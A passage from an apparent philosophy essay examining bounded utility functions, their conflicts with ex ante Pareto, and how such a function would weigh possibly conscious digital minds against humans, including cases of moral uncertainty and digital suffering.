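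If another 10^15 good lives exist in the background, the agent once again accepts the original toss for the 10^12 minds, even though it offers each mind exactly what it did before. The toss adds about 1.05 × 10^-6 to expected utility, compared with 1.00 × 10^-6 for the sure unit.

Even without those extra lives, the agent also accepts if the operator tosses a separate coin for each of the 10^12 minds. About half of them will then win, so total welfare is almost certain to be higher than with the sure unit, and expected utility is 0.53 instead of 0.52. Each mind faces the same chances as with the shared coin, but there is no longer a 50% chance that they all get nothing.

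A defender of bounded utility can say that this is why ex ante Pareto is wrong. A list of what each mind stands to gain or lose leaves out whether they would all lose together, and it may be reasonable to give up something to avoid a collective failure. This matters for digital minds because copies that depend on the same software could easily all lose together. But, as with the earlier long shots, caution doesn't explain why the agent should accept the shared coin when 10^15 other beings are doing well.

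### Kosonen's general argument

The coin example assumes that a prospect is better for a being whenever it offers more expected welfare. The philosopher John Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis. Someone could reject it and say that each being should be cautious about its own welfare. If that caution matched the risk aversion built into the bounded function, the conflict might disappear.

Kosonen answers with a case about a woman called Alice, who can have either one unit of welfare for certain or a coin toss that gives her three units on heads and none on tails. If she is the only being in the world, the illustrative function ranks the toss higher, because the gain of two units outweighs the loss of one. Suppose the toss is also better for Alice herself.

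Now suppose there are also many other people, whom Alice's choice doesn't affect. Their lives are very good if the coin lands heads, with a total welfare of 10^12, and neutral if it lands tails. Alice's possible loss still lowers utility by about 10^-12, but her possible gain now raises it by only half that, because on heads total welfare is already so high that extra welfare adds less utility. The sure unit is therefore better overall, although the toss is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

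In her most general argument, she assumes nothing about how cautious Alice is. Alice is offered an even bet in which she gains or loses one unit of welfare. If taking it were at least as good overall as declining it, whatever the background, each extra unit of total welfare would have to add at least as much utility as the one before. After n units, utility would have risen by at least n times what the first unit added, so it could have no ceiling. By the same reasoning in reverse, if declining were at least as good whatever the background, utility could have no floor.

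A function with both a ceiling and a floor must therefore favour declining at some backgrounds and taking the bet at others. The illustrative function favours declining when the total is well above zero and taking the bet when it is well below. One of the two options must be at least as good for Alice as the other, yet at some background the function ranks that option lower, even though the choice affects nobody else. This contradicts a weak form of ex ante Pareto, which says that an option at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall.

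The exponential function 1 − exp(−W/K) has no lower bound, so this last argument doesn't apply to it, but the case of Alice and the others still does. On heads, the others' welfare reduces the value of her gain by a factor of e, which leaves it smaller than her possible loss.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The conflict follows from a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which many philosophers consider one of the best arguments for utilitarianism. Suppose that what is better for each individual and what is better overall both follow the axioms of expected utility theory. If ex ante Pareto also holds, overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. A bounded function of the total is not a weighted sum, because how much one being's welfare adds depends on everyone else's. Anyone who adopts such a function must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises, and Kosonen shows that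 ex ante Pareto is the one that fails.

Allowing slight violations of the Pareto conditions would do little to make a bounded utility function possible. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the violations stay within some limit, overall utility can differ from a weighted sum by at most half that limit. A function that curves strongly over the range of possible totals must therefore violate the conditions by a correspondingly large amount.

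Dropping expected utility theory at the social level would not help much either. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel explains that, under weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance together lead to a sum of individual utilities. Statewise dominance is the principle that a prospect is better if it is certain to turn out better. The illustrative function satisfies this principle, so it must violate ex ante Pareto.

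One could instead doubt that "better for each person" is clear enough for the principle to make sense. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how one describes that person. For example, suppose one of a thousand digital minds will receive a benefit. The mind on a particular server has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it, but "the mind that will receive the benefit" is certain to get it, and both descriptions may refer to the same mind.

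This is a serious problem for lotteries among digital minds, especially when it is unclear whether a copy is a new individual. It doesn't affect the shared coin case. Every mind gets 2.1 units on heads and nothing on tails, so each has the same prospects however one describes it.

### Pareto conflicts without a bound

Other ways to avoid fanaticism also conflict with ex ante Pareto. One proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air during a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is small enough to ignore. Firing therefore seems better for each person, although the bullet will probably hit someone. A person who ignores small probabilities must reject ex ante Pareto to condemn the shot. Kosonen concludes that the principle gives no reason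 to prefer this proposal to a bound on utility.

Average utilitarianism avoids the conflict if there is a limit to how good an individual life can be. But as Kosonen points out, it can then be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones.

Unbounded theories have trouble with gambles with infinitely many possible results. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) considers Anteriority, a principle related to ex ante Pareto. Under this principle, two prospects are equally good if they offer every possible person the same chance of existing and the same chances of each level of welfare. He tests it on two ways of sharing out welfare between two people, Ann and Bob. In the unequal version, a fair coin decides who gets more.

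| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal version: each person gets | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Equal version: total | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Unequal version: one gets 2, the other gets | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Unequal version: total | 6 | 10 | 18 | … |

In both versions, Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of two units, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. The versions are therefore equally good according to Anteriority. But the unequal version is two units better in every column, so anyone who cares only about total welfare and accepts stochastic dominance must prefer it.

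Total utilitarians could avoid this example by holding that there is a limit to how good a life can be. That reply doesn't work against Goodsell's main case, because everyone in it has the same level of welfare and only the number of people varies. The case works like the games H and T, with Jupiter and Saturn in place of the two galaxies. An agent on Jupiter can arrange either that exactly one planet gains people or that both or neither do. No possible person's chance of existing depends on this choice, yet the two arrangements have different values. Since the better choice for Jupiter depends on what someone has already arranged on Saturn, Goodsell also considers the Egyptology objection indecisive.

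Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, find a similar conflict in an infinite population, even when the only benefit is cake. They divide the population into a red team and a blue team. The nth cohort of each team has 2^(n^2) people, so the first has 2, the second 16, and the third 512. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses determines who gets cake.

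| Toss on which the first heads appears | 1 | 2 | 3 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes if one randomly chosen team wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | … |
| Cakes if both teams can win | 0 | 4 | 32 | … |

When one team wins, cake goes to the cohort in that team whose number equals the number of tosses. When both teams can win, cake goes to the cohort numbered one lower in each team. Each person has the same chance of getting cake either way, so ex ante Pareto ranks the two arrangements as equal. But the first arrangement always gives out more cakes, so statewise dominance ranks it higher.

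Hong and Russell generalise this into a theorem that doesn't require utilitarianism or expected utility theory. It leaves four principles to choose from, and at least one has to go:

- Without statewise dominance, a prospect can fail to be better even though it is certain to turn out better.
- Without stochastic compensation, a larger chance of a benefit can be worse for someone than a smaller chance of the same benefit, and making the benefit bigger may not help.
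- Without interpersonal compensation, gains to some people cannot always make up for losses to others. This means giving people unequal weight or giving up most comparisons between outcomes.
- Without ex ante Pareto, a prospect can be better for every individual without being better overall.

An impartial total utilitarian who keeps both statewise dominance and stochastic compensation must give up ex ante Pareto, just as a defender of bounded utility does. This weakens Kosonen's objection, since summing utilities without a bound doesn't always preserve ex ante Pareto.

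However, the unbounded sum violates ex ante Pareto only in cases with infinitely many possible outcomes. For any finite group of digital minds, it ranks the shared coin above the sure unit, as the principle requires. The illustrative function violates the principle with one coin toss and a finite population, and the possibility of populations that large is one reason to discuss digital minds. Someone who thinks ex ante Pareto fails only when infinity is involved can still count this violation against the bound.

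A bounded theory can keep ex ante Pareto if it gives up equal treatment. Suppose there is a limit to how good each life can be, and the theory multiplies each being's utility by a fixed weight. If the weights add up to a finite number, overall utility is a weighted sum, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, and has a ceiling however many beings there are. But the weights must shrink towards zero along any endless list of beings, so some digital minds would count for almost nothing, whatever their lives were like. Hong and Russell think this is wildly unfair.

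Rejecting ex ante Pareto also makes it harder to say when reducing a risk is an improvement. Suppose 10^12 digital minds would each have one unit of welfare, but a fault could leave them with none. In one design, the fault has a 50% chance of affecting all of them at once. In another, it has an independent 60% chance of affecting each mind. With 10^11 other good lives in the background, the illustrative function gives the first design an expected utility of 0.31 and the second 0.33. The agent therefore chooses the second design, even though it makes every mind more likely to end up with no welfare.

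## Deciding without knowing whether digital minds are conscious or where the bound lies

An agent with a bounded utility function who does not know how much welfare exists can act on a possibility it thinks very unlikely. In Beckstead and Thomas's "Lingering doubt", the case of the utopia with a doubtful history, the agent may prefer an action that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true to one that helps everyone alive if the official history is true.

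When the background is uncertain, the expected utility of a small benefit is a sum over the possible backgrounds. Each background in which the benefit arrives contributes its probability times the slope of the utility function there. In the earlier illustration, the conspiracy theory had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, but the utility function was about 830,000 times as steep if it was. A benefit that arrives either way therefore gets 99.9% of its expected utility from the case in which the theory is true.

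Like doubt about whether digital minds will ever exist, this changes the ranking of small benefits only if one of them depends on the same fact that determines how much welfare there is. Beckstead and Thomas think that modestly helping everyone alive would be an important consideration even with some risk that the official history is false. They also use the case to weaken one of the main attractions of a bound, that it avoids long shots, because a bounded theory also implies that we should take some long shots.

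### Whether digital minds are conscious

If only conscious beings have welfare, helping digital minds does good only if they are conscious, which is also the case in which extra welfare adds the least utility. If 10^15 of them are conscious and live well, helping one adds welfare, but utility is already close to its bound and rises very little. If none of them is conscious, the background population is small and extra welfare adds a lot of utility, but helping a digital mind adds no welfare.

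Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 10^15 digital minds have good lives and a 90% chance that they have no welfare. With the illustrative function, one unit of welfare for a human adds 0.9 × 8.3 × 10^-13 + 0.1 × 10^-18 to expected utility, or about 7.5 × 10^-13. One unit for a digital mind adds 0.1 × 10^-18, or 10^-19. Giving one unit to one human is therefore worth as much as giving one unit to each of about 7.5 million digital minds. An agent who maximised expected total welfare would consider it worth only as much as giving one unit to each of ten.

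If p is the probability that digital minds are conscious, and R is the factor by which their welfare would lower marginal value, then helping one human is worth as much as helping 1 + R(1 − p)/p digital minds. For an unbounded sum, R is 1, so the number is 1/p. For the illustrative function, R is about 830,000.

| Chance that digital minds are conscious | Digital minds that match one human, illustrative function | The same for expected total welfare |
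|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 100 |
| 10% | 7.5 million | 10 |
| 50% | 830,000 | 2 |
| 90% | 92,000 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 8,400 | 1.01 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The last row agrees with the earlier finding that a large digital population does not by itself make the agent favour humans. Adding even a slight doubt that digital minds are conscious does. The agent still counts a human twice as much as a digital mind when the chance that digital minds lack consciousness is only one in 830,000. Nobody is that confident about machine consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues give illustrative probabilities that current language models are conscious, ranging from below 0.01 to about 0.8. If there were 10^15 such models and they might have good lives, the agent would count a human more than 200,000 times as much as one of them at any of these probabilities.

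The size of the population matters as much as the probability. The next table keeps the chance of consciousness at 10%.

| Digital minds that would have good lives if conscious | Digital minds that match one human |
|---|---|
| 10^9 | 10.02 |
| 10^11 | 12 |
| 10^12 | 34 |
| 10^13 | 920 |
| 10^14 | 76,000 |
| 10^15 | 7.5 million |

With a billion digital minds, the agent treats them almost exactly as an unbounded theory would. It does the same with a very large population whose average welfare is zero, because total welfare is then the same whether or not the minds are conscious. The agent discounts digital minds heavily only when their population is very large and they would already be doing well if conscious.

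The agent can still care a great deal about digital minds as a group. A policy that turned all 10^15 digital lives from neutral to good would add 0.908 to utility if they are conscious, or 0.091 in expectation if the chance of that is 10%. Giving humanity another 10^11 good lives instead would add 0.076, so the agent narrowly prefers the policy for digital minds. Once that policy has succeeded, though, the agent would rather help one human than a million digital minds.

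The calculation also assumes that digital minds are either all conscious or all not. If each had an independent 10% chance, about 10^14 of them would almost certainly be conscious. The background would then be large whichever being the agent helped, and the figure would be ten again. Real digital minds probably fall somewhere in between, since copies of one model are presumably all conscious or all not, while systems with very different designs might differ. An agent with the illustrative function would therefore favour unusual designs. If a few thousand minds of a rare type also had a 10% chance of being conscious, independent of whether the common type is, one unit for a rare mind would be worth about 750,000 times as much as one unit for a common mind, even though the rare mind is no more likely to be conscious.

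Uncertainty about animal welfare has a similar effect. If unweighted wild mammals had certainly contributed 6.6 × 10^15 good lives' worth of welfare, adding the digital minds would change little, and helping one human would be worth as much as helping about 13 digital minds. But suppose the agent is only 90% sure that the mammals contributed this much, and thinks they otherwise contributed nothing. The 10% chance that they contributed nothing then accounts for nearly all the expected utility of helping a human, and the number of digital minds rises back to about 6.4 million.

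An agent with a bounded utility function has little reason to find out whether digital minds are conscious. Suppose it can give one unit of welfare to a human or 1,000 units shared among digital minds, and there is a 10% chance that digital minds are conscious. Without further evidence, the agent helps the human. Proof that the digital minds are conscious would reverse the choice, but neither option would then add much utility. The agent would therefore give up only about 0.0001 units of human welfare to learn the answer before choosing. An agent who maximised expected total welfare would help the digital minds without further evidence, but would give up 0.9 units to learn the answer first. Research on machine consciousness could still be worthwhile for the bounded agent, mainly because it would inform decisions about whole populations.

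The figure of 7.5 million depends heavily on how fast the curve flattens. It is about 16,000 for the slowly flattening bounded function compared earlier, about 8,200 for the logarithm, which has no bound, and about 10^435 for the exponential function. The exponential function had the advantage that independent backgrounds don't affect choices made with it, but that advantage doesn't apply here, because the welfare of digital minds is not independent of whether helping them does any good.

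### How much welfare a digital mind has

Similar results follow if digital minds are certainly conscious but nobody knows how much welfare they can have. Suppose there are 10^15 digital minds, all living as well as they can. They all have the same capacity for welfare, which is equally likely to be a thousandth of a human's or a thousand times a human's. The agent can improve either a human life or a digital one by 1% of its capacity. In expectation, the digital improvement contains 500 times as much welfare as the human one, but the illustrative function makes the human improvement 1,000 times as valuable. If digital minds have the larger capacity, total welfare is equivalent to 10^18 good human lives and nothing the agent does adds much utility, so the agent acts as if they had the smaller capacity.

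The 500-fold advantage for digital minds under an unbounded sum depends on using human welfare as the unit. If the unit is instead a digital mind's welfare, a human has either a thousand times as much or a thousandth as much, and the expected improvement is 500 times as large for the human as for the digital mind. Philosophers call this a two-envelopes problem. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* discusses it for animals, where fixing the value of human welfare tends to give animals more priority than fixing the value of animal welfare. The essay concludes that anyone comparing values across such possibilities must say explicitly what stays the same.

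With the illustrative function, the human improvement is more valuable whether K is measured in human or digital lives, but for different reasons. If K is 10^12 human lives, the agent neglects the possibility that digital welfare is enormous. If K is 10^12 digital lives, the human improvement is still about 450 times as valuable as the digital one. The background is then large in both cases, and the agent favours humans because they might have much more welfare than digital minds.

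### Solipsism

Average utilitarianism has the same weakness in a more extreme form, as *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* explains. One more unit of welfare raises the average by one divided by the number of beings, so it matters most if there are few beings. If solipsism is true and only oneself exists, it raises the average by a full unit.

The paper's example is Ava, an average utilitarian who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion and otherwise believes there are 10^18 beings with welfare. She can take one unit for herself or give a thousand others a thousand units each. If other people exist, the generous option raises the average by 10^6/10^18, or 10^-12. The selfish option raises the average by one unit if she is alone, which is worth 10^-9 in expectation. She should therefore be selfish, although she is almost certain that the generous option does a million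 times more good.

The paper defends one in a billion as a rough lower limit on the probability of solipsism. It starts from at least a 10% chance that our ordinary view of the world is fundamentally wrong. At least a tenth of that should go to alternatives that philosophers have already thought of, and solipsism does not seem millions of times less plausible than the rest of them. The argument also works with less exotic possibilities. An average utilitarian who is 99% sure that the universe will contain 10^50 beings, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will contain 10^20, should base her choices almost entirely on the second possibility. The paper notes that such a person would give almost no weight to hypotheses on which insects or relatively simple AI systems are sentient, even if she thought those hypotheses very probable.

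The illustrative function gives solipsism much less influence, because its slope is never more than 1/K, even in an empty world. One more unit of welfare would add about a million times as much utility if solipsism were true as it would in the large world, so a one-in-a-billion chance of solipsism raises the weight of one's own welfare by only a thousandth. This influence grows with the number of good lives in the rest of the world. At the same odds, one's own welfare counts double once there are about 3 × 10^16 of them. With the exponential function, that happens at about 2 × 10^13, and in the large world the agent would be almost completely selfish.

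An anthropic argument might save average utilitarianism from this objection. On the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people, in proportion to how many they contain. *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* shows that this divides the probability of solipsism by about the number of people who exist if solipsism is false. In that case, a benefit to one person also raises the average by only the size of the benefit divided by that number, so the two effects cancel and Ava should be generous after all.

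This reply does not carry over well to digital minds. The number of humans is the same whether or not digital minds are conscious, so a person who knows she is human gets no extra reason to believe that digital minds are conscious. Someone who did not know whether she was human or digital could use the anthropic argument, and it would raise her credence that digital minds are conscious from 10% to 99.9%. Even then, one human would match several hundred digital minds under the illustrative function, because the function's slope falls with the square of the background and the anthropic argument compensates for only one factor of the background.

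In a written debate in March 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the independent researcher Michael St Jules worried that theories on which each further being matters less end up endorsing egoism, or at least greatly favouring the beings whose moral status is most certain. For digital minds, the calculations above support this worry when the population is large and well off. The resulting bias towards humans is odd, because the function counts everyone's welfare equally. It comes entirely from combining that function with uncertainty.

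### Where the bound might lie

All these results assume a K of 10^12 good lives, and most of them would not hold if K were much higher. People who have proposed a bound rarely say where it is. In the same debate, the philosopher William MacAskill described a case that helps to locate one. In his "Common-sense Eutopia", a very large population lives extremely well, free from war and with complete scientific understanding, but never leaves the solar system and dies out in about five billion years.

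Humanity could in principle reach about 10^22 stars. If value is proportional to scale, MacAskill's Common-sense Eutopia achieves less than one part in 10^22 of what is possible. A 1-in-10^22 chance of an ideal society around every star, with near-term extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed Common-sense Eutopia. MacAskill finds this wild and considers it the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. He also objects to a gamble that doesn't involve tiny probabilities, with a 10% chance of a Common-sense Eutopia 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction.

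The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that if value levels off at a high enough point, futures could still be many orders of magnitude better than the present. MacAskill replied that people who believe in an upper bound do so because of common-sense intuition, and that such a bound, if there is one, is probably "really low in cosmic scales". He thinks Common-sense Eutopia would already be more than halfway to it. But he called views with diminishing value "really problematic" too, and said he had no positive view that he was excited about.

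His two gambles give some idea of what K would have to be. Let W be the welfare of Common-sense Eutopia, and ignore all other welfare. With the illustrative function, any finite K leads us to reject the 1-in-10^22 gamble, so we learn little from it about the height of the bound. Rejecting the 10% gamble requires K to be less than 18W. Common-sense Eutopia is more than halfway to the bound only if K is less than W.

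If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, W is about 5 × 10^17 good lives. A K of that size is low on a cosmic scale, but it is 500,000 times the illustrative K. Adding 10^15 good digital lives would reduce marginal value by only 0.4%, and with a 10% chance of consciousness, one human would count as much as 10.04 digital minds. MacAskill's intuition therefore doesn't support the dramatic figures above unless the digital population is hundreds of times larger than 10^15, or K is far below the limit his case sets.

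Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker who took part in the debate, was sceptical of any such number. He thought it would be very strange if it were "written in the stars" that having 10^12 people is great but having more is no better. David Manheim asked whether variety could explain a limit. If many identical or nearly identical lives add little value, a modest number of people could realise most of the value possible. That would give a reason for the bound, but it would apply especially to digital minds, which are easy to copy.

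Mogensen also mentioned the argument that derives a bound from the axioms of expected utility theory, and MacAskill agreed with it. This argument doesn't limit how high the bound is, so someone persuaded by it alone could set K at 10^100 and ignore digital populations of any realistic size. Of the two reasons for a bound, only common-sense intuition gives it a definite height.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that the height of the bound may not matter much if it applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe probably contains so many alien civilisations that humanity can change its total value only slightly, so an agent with bounded utility would in practice treat value as proportional to the resources humanity uses well.

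If the agent is sure that the universe is full of welfare, that argument works for the illustrative function but not for the exponential one. Uncertainty undermines it, for the reason Lingering doubt illustrates. An agent might be 99% sure that the background contains 10^25 good lives, and think that it otherwise contains 10^11. Suppose this agent must choose between 10^12 extra good lives for certain and a 1% chance of 10^15. If value were proportional to the number of good lives, the gamble would be favoured by ten to one. With the illustrative function, the agent favours the sure lives by almost fifty to one, because nearly all the expected utility comes from the 1% chance that the background contains only 10^11 lives.

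The height of the bound also affects how much survival matters compared with what happens afterwards. If almost any surviving civilisation would get close to the bound, preventing extinction would matter far more than improving the future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers this argument as one of three possible justifications for focusing on existential risk alone, and finds all three inadequate.

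### Putting theories on one scale

Someone unsure where the bound lies might assign a probability to each candidate theory and maximise the probability-weighted average utility. This requires measuring utility on a common scale across theories. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change how it ranks the options, so the theories themselves don't determine how a unit of utility in one compares with a unit in another.

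One option is to set the distance from an empty world to the upper bound at 1 in every theory, as the illustrative function already does for any K. With a background of b, the slope K/(K + b)^2 is greatest when K equals b. If K is much smaller than b, the world's value is already close to the bound, and if K is much larger, the same range covers so many lives that one more adds little value. Another option is to give the first good life in an otherwise empty world the same value in every theory, which multiplies the slope by K.

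| Theory | Weight of one more good life in the large world, same range | The same, with equal value for the first life |
|---|---|---|
| K = 10^12 | 10^-18 | 0.000001 |
| K = 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^-16 | 0.25 |
| K = 10^18 | 10^-18 | 0.998 |
| Unbounded sum | none | 1 |

Under the same-range method, the amount of existing welfare determines which theory has the most influence. If an agent divides its credence equally between a K of 10^12 and a K of 10^15, the lower K gets about 830 times as much weight as the higher K in the small world, while the higher K gets 250 times as much as the lower in the large world. The arrival of digital minds would therefore make the agent act on a different moral theory without any new evidence about which is true.

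Giving the first life equal value under every theory favours theories with high bounds, and an unbounded sum most of all. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a bounded theory with a K of 10^12 and 1% in the unbounded sum. The bounded theory outweighs the unbounded one by about 80 to 1 in the small world, but the unbounded theory outweighs it by about 10,000 to 1 in the large world, because the bounded theory implies that almost nothing is at stake there. The 1% credence also shrinks the bias against digital minds that might not be conscious. If they have a 10% chance of being conscious, one human counts as much as about 750 of them, instead of 7.5 million under the bounded theory alone. With 10% credence in the unbounded sum, the number falls to about 77.

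Matching the two theories at the first life in an empty world is debatable. If we instead match them on the value of one more life in the large world, the bounded theory would have 99% of the weight there and would outweigh the unbounded sum by about 82 million to one in the small world. This is the two-envelopes problem again, applied to moral theories instead of estimates of welfare.

An unbounded theory cannot, in principle, be given the same range as the others, but one can use its range from extinction to the best future humanity could achieve. Forethought objects that this makes a theory's influence depend on the size of the reachable universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this method, someone who learned this would have had to give the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its previous weight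 in choices of a fixed size, which seems absurd.

Variance normalisation instead assigns the same value under every theory to the difference between an average outcome and one a standard deviation better, according to some fixed distribution of outcomes. Forethought finds this more plausible, partly because it doesn't make the stakes higher in general for any one theory. Baker (2024) objects to this feature in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. He argues that statistical methods avoid fanaticism only by making the agent insensitive to how much is at stake according to each theory, even though sensitivity to stakes was a main reason for averaging across theories.

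Forethought also tries comparing theories in pairs. Bad things seem to be equally bad under an unbounded theory and one with only an upper bound. The distance from zero to the upper bound seems to be the same under a theory with only an upper bound and one with both bounds. Together, these comparisons place all three theories on one scale, and more is at stake under the unbounded theory than under the others.

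The choice of method can reverse a practical decision. Forethought compares a cautious option with a bold one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of a society like Common-sense Eutopia, a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of the best future. The bold option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is set to be the same for all three theories, the cautious option is far better. It is slightly better under variance normalisation, but under the pairwise method the bold option is much better. Forethought draws no firm conclusion about which method is right, but thinks that on the most plausible ones, unbounded theories should have more influence over choices between good futures.

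### How fanaticism spreads from one theory to the rest

Beckstead and Thomas show that some of this does not depend on the scale. They apply Harsanyi's theorem to moral theories instead of people, with the agent's preferences in place of overall betterness and ex ante Pareto as a condition on how the agent responds when the theories agree. The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the utility functions of all the theories in which the agent has some credence. If any of these functions has no upper bound, neither does the sum, so the agent is fanatical.

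The weights must be positive but can be as small as one likes, so choosing a different scale changes only how large a prize must be before the agent gambles on it. Kosonen's example is a charity with a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. In the small world, an agent with 1% credence in the unbounded sum, on the scale that gives the first life equal value, still prefers to save one life for certain, but would take the gamble if the prize were ten times as large. In the large world, the agent values the original gamble about ten times as much as the sure life.

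Beckstead and Thomas qualify the argument in two ways. They say that the condition about agreement between theories is most plausible when moral uncertainty is independent of factual uncertainty. They also assume that every theory counts the prize as good to some extent, or at least limits how bad it can be. Otherwise, the badness of more lives on one theory could cancel out their goodness on another. Neither qualification weakens the argument for someone who is unsure only about where the bound on welfare lies, since all the candidate theories then agree that more welfare is better.

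Baker considers an argument that every acceptable moral theory must be bounded because every rational person's utility function is bounded. He replies that it seems rational to value happy days equally, however many one has had, and to be risk-neutral about them. Even someone who finds the case for bounded utility strong could hardly be certain of it, and any remaining credence in an unbounded theory is enough to bring that theory into the expected value calculation.

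Some approaches to moral uncertainty avoid the result by rejecting its assumptions. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend "My Favourite Theory", on which an agent follows the theory it finds most probable and ignores the others. An agent with 51% credence in the illustrative function and 49% in the unbounded sum would then treat one human as equal to 7.5 million possibly conscious digital minds. If the credences were reversed, the figure would be ten. The answer also depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 40% credence in the unbounded sum, 30% in a K of 10^12 and 30% in a K of 10^15 would follow the unbounded sum, despite having 60% credence that there is a bound.

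Normative externalists such as Brian Weatherson may deny that any interesting rules govern how to act under uncertainty between moral theories. If they are right, a small credence in an unbounded theory creates no pressure towards fanaticism. But their view also gives no guidance to someone who must decide how to treat digital minds before knowing whether there is a bound, or how high it is.

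## Digital suffering and the lower bound

The calculations so far assume that digital minds live well or have no welfare at all. Participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad disagreed about whether digital welfare would be positive or negative overall, so the case in which digital minds suffer also matters. Suppose 10^15 digital minds each have a welfare of −1, and 10^11 other beings have good lives. The illustrative function gives this world a utility of −0.999, close to its lower bound of −1. Relieving one sufferer by raising its welfare from −1 to 0 adds about 10^-18 to utility. If that mind were the only sufferer, relieving it would add 8.3 × 10^-13, about 830,000 times as much.

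The agent still prefers relieving two minds to relieving one. But relieving 90% of the 10^15 minds raises utility only from −0.999 to −0.990, while relieving them all raises it to 0.091. More than half of that larger gain comes from relieving the last trillion minds, a thousandth of the total. The agent would therefore rather have a 1% chance of relieving everyone than relieve 90% for certain.

### Negative timidity

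Beckstead and Thomas define versions of timidity and fanaticism for bad outcomes. A theory is negatively timid if, however small a drop in probability must be to count as "slight", there is some amount of suffering and some slight drop in its probability that is worth having even if the suffering becomes far greater. A theory is negatively fanatical if, for any guaranteed amount of suffering and any positive probability, some larger finite amount at that probability is worse. In their example, a negatively fanatical person prefers 1,000 years of certain suffering to a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some much longer period.

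The devil's deals also apply in reverse to suffering, so any theory that keeps transitivity must be either negatively timid or negatively fanatical. Under expected utility theory, negative timidity requires a lower bound on utility. With the illustrative function, the agent prefers a 99.8% chance of 10^50 suffering lives to the certainty of 10^15. It accepts a 99.8% chance of 10^35 times as much suffering in return for a 1 in 500 chance of avoiding it altogether.

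Beckstead and Thomas think both negative properties are roughly as counterintuitive as the positive ones, but they find negative timidity especially implausible. One reason is that extra years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. It is easier to believe that a long happy life eventually becomes repetitive, or that the world needs only so many happy people, than that a person's agony matters less because many others are in agony too.

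Their other reason is that a function that levels off at the bottom makes the agent seek risk when outcomes are bad, whereas levelling off at the top makes it cautious about good outcomes, which at least resembles prudence. Suppose a coin toss will bring 10^25 suffering lives on heads and change nothing on tails. An agent with the illustrative function would let the number on heads rise to 10^80 in exchange for one extra good life on tails, because 10^25 suffering lives already bring utility within 10^-13 of the lower bound.

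The proposal to ignore the extreme ends of a prospect's range of outcomes is even stranger when applied to suffering. If the probability of 10^80 suffering lives were just below the threshold, that prospect would be no worse than one where the probability of a single suffering life was just above it. Beckstead and Thomas do not think anyone can defend that view.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) rejects a limit on the badness of suffering for similar reasons. If there were such a limit, once enough people were suffering, it would for practical purposes not be bad at all for more people to endure extreme agony. He finds this much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, a well-known difficulty for total utilitarianism. According to that conclusion, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth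 living.

The main argument for a lower bound is that fanaticism about suffering is also hard to accept. Without a lower bound, there can be a St Petersburg gamble over numbers of suffering lives that is worse than every one of its possible outcomes. A defender of the bound can also point out that extra suffering always lowers utility, and that a much higher K would let each of 10^15 sufferers keep nearly all their weight.

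### Happy minds alongside suffering ones

Now suppose that another 10^15 digital minds are happy, each with a welfare of 1. Their welfare cancels that of the sufferers, so the total returns to 10^11 and utility to 0.091. Relieving one sufferer is again worth 8.3 × 10^-13, which is 830,000 times as much as it was worth without the happy minds, even though the sufferer's life is just as bad and the happy minds may be in another galaxy.

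If another 10^15 happy minds exist, the value of relief falls back to about 10^-18. Relief is most valuable when happiness and suffering exactly balance. A defender could say that a unit of welfare adds the most value to a world whose total welfare is near zero, but this seems to have little to do with the person in pain. Parfit holds that others' happiness cannot reduce the badness of suffering in a life not worth living, because what happens to other people is irrelevant to it. On this view, the happiness of strangers cannot make the pain more important either.

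Adding happy minds also changes which risks the agent takes. With only the sufferers and the 10^11 other beings, the agent accepts a 1% chance of relieving everyone over relieving nine in ten for certain. With 10^15 happy minds elsewhere, it takes the gamble only if the chance of relieving everyone is about 99.99%. Relieving nine in ten then brings utility close to its upper bound, so the agent has little reason to risk that gain to relieve the rest.

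Offsetting suffering with happiness is controversial even without a bound. Creating 10^15 happy minds raises total welfare as much as relieving 10^15 suffering ones, so any function of the total treats the two as equally good. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes a view on which ethics is about solving problems, and creating an unproblematic state in one place does not cancel a problem elsewhere, because the people with the problem still have it. The philosopher Simon Knutsson doubts that there is a factual answer, free of value judgements, to whether a population's happiness and suffering add up to a positive sum. If he is right, adding up the total requires a value judgement before anyone applies a bound.

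### Separate totals for good and bad lives

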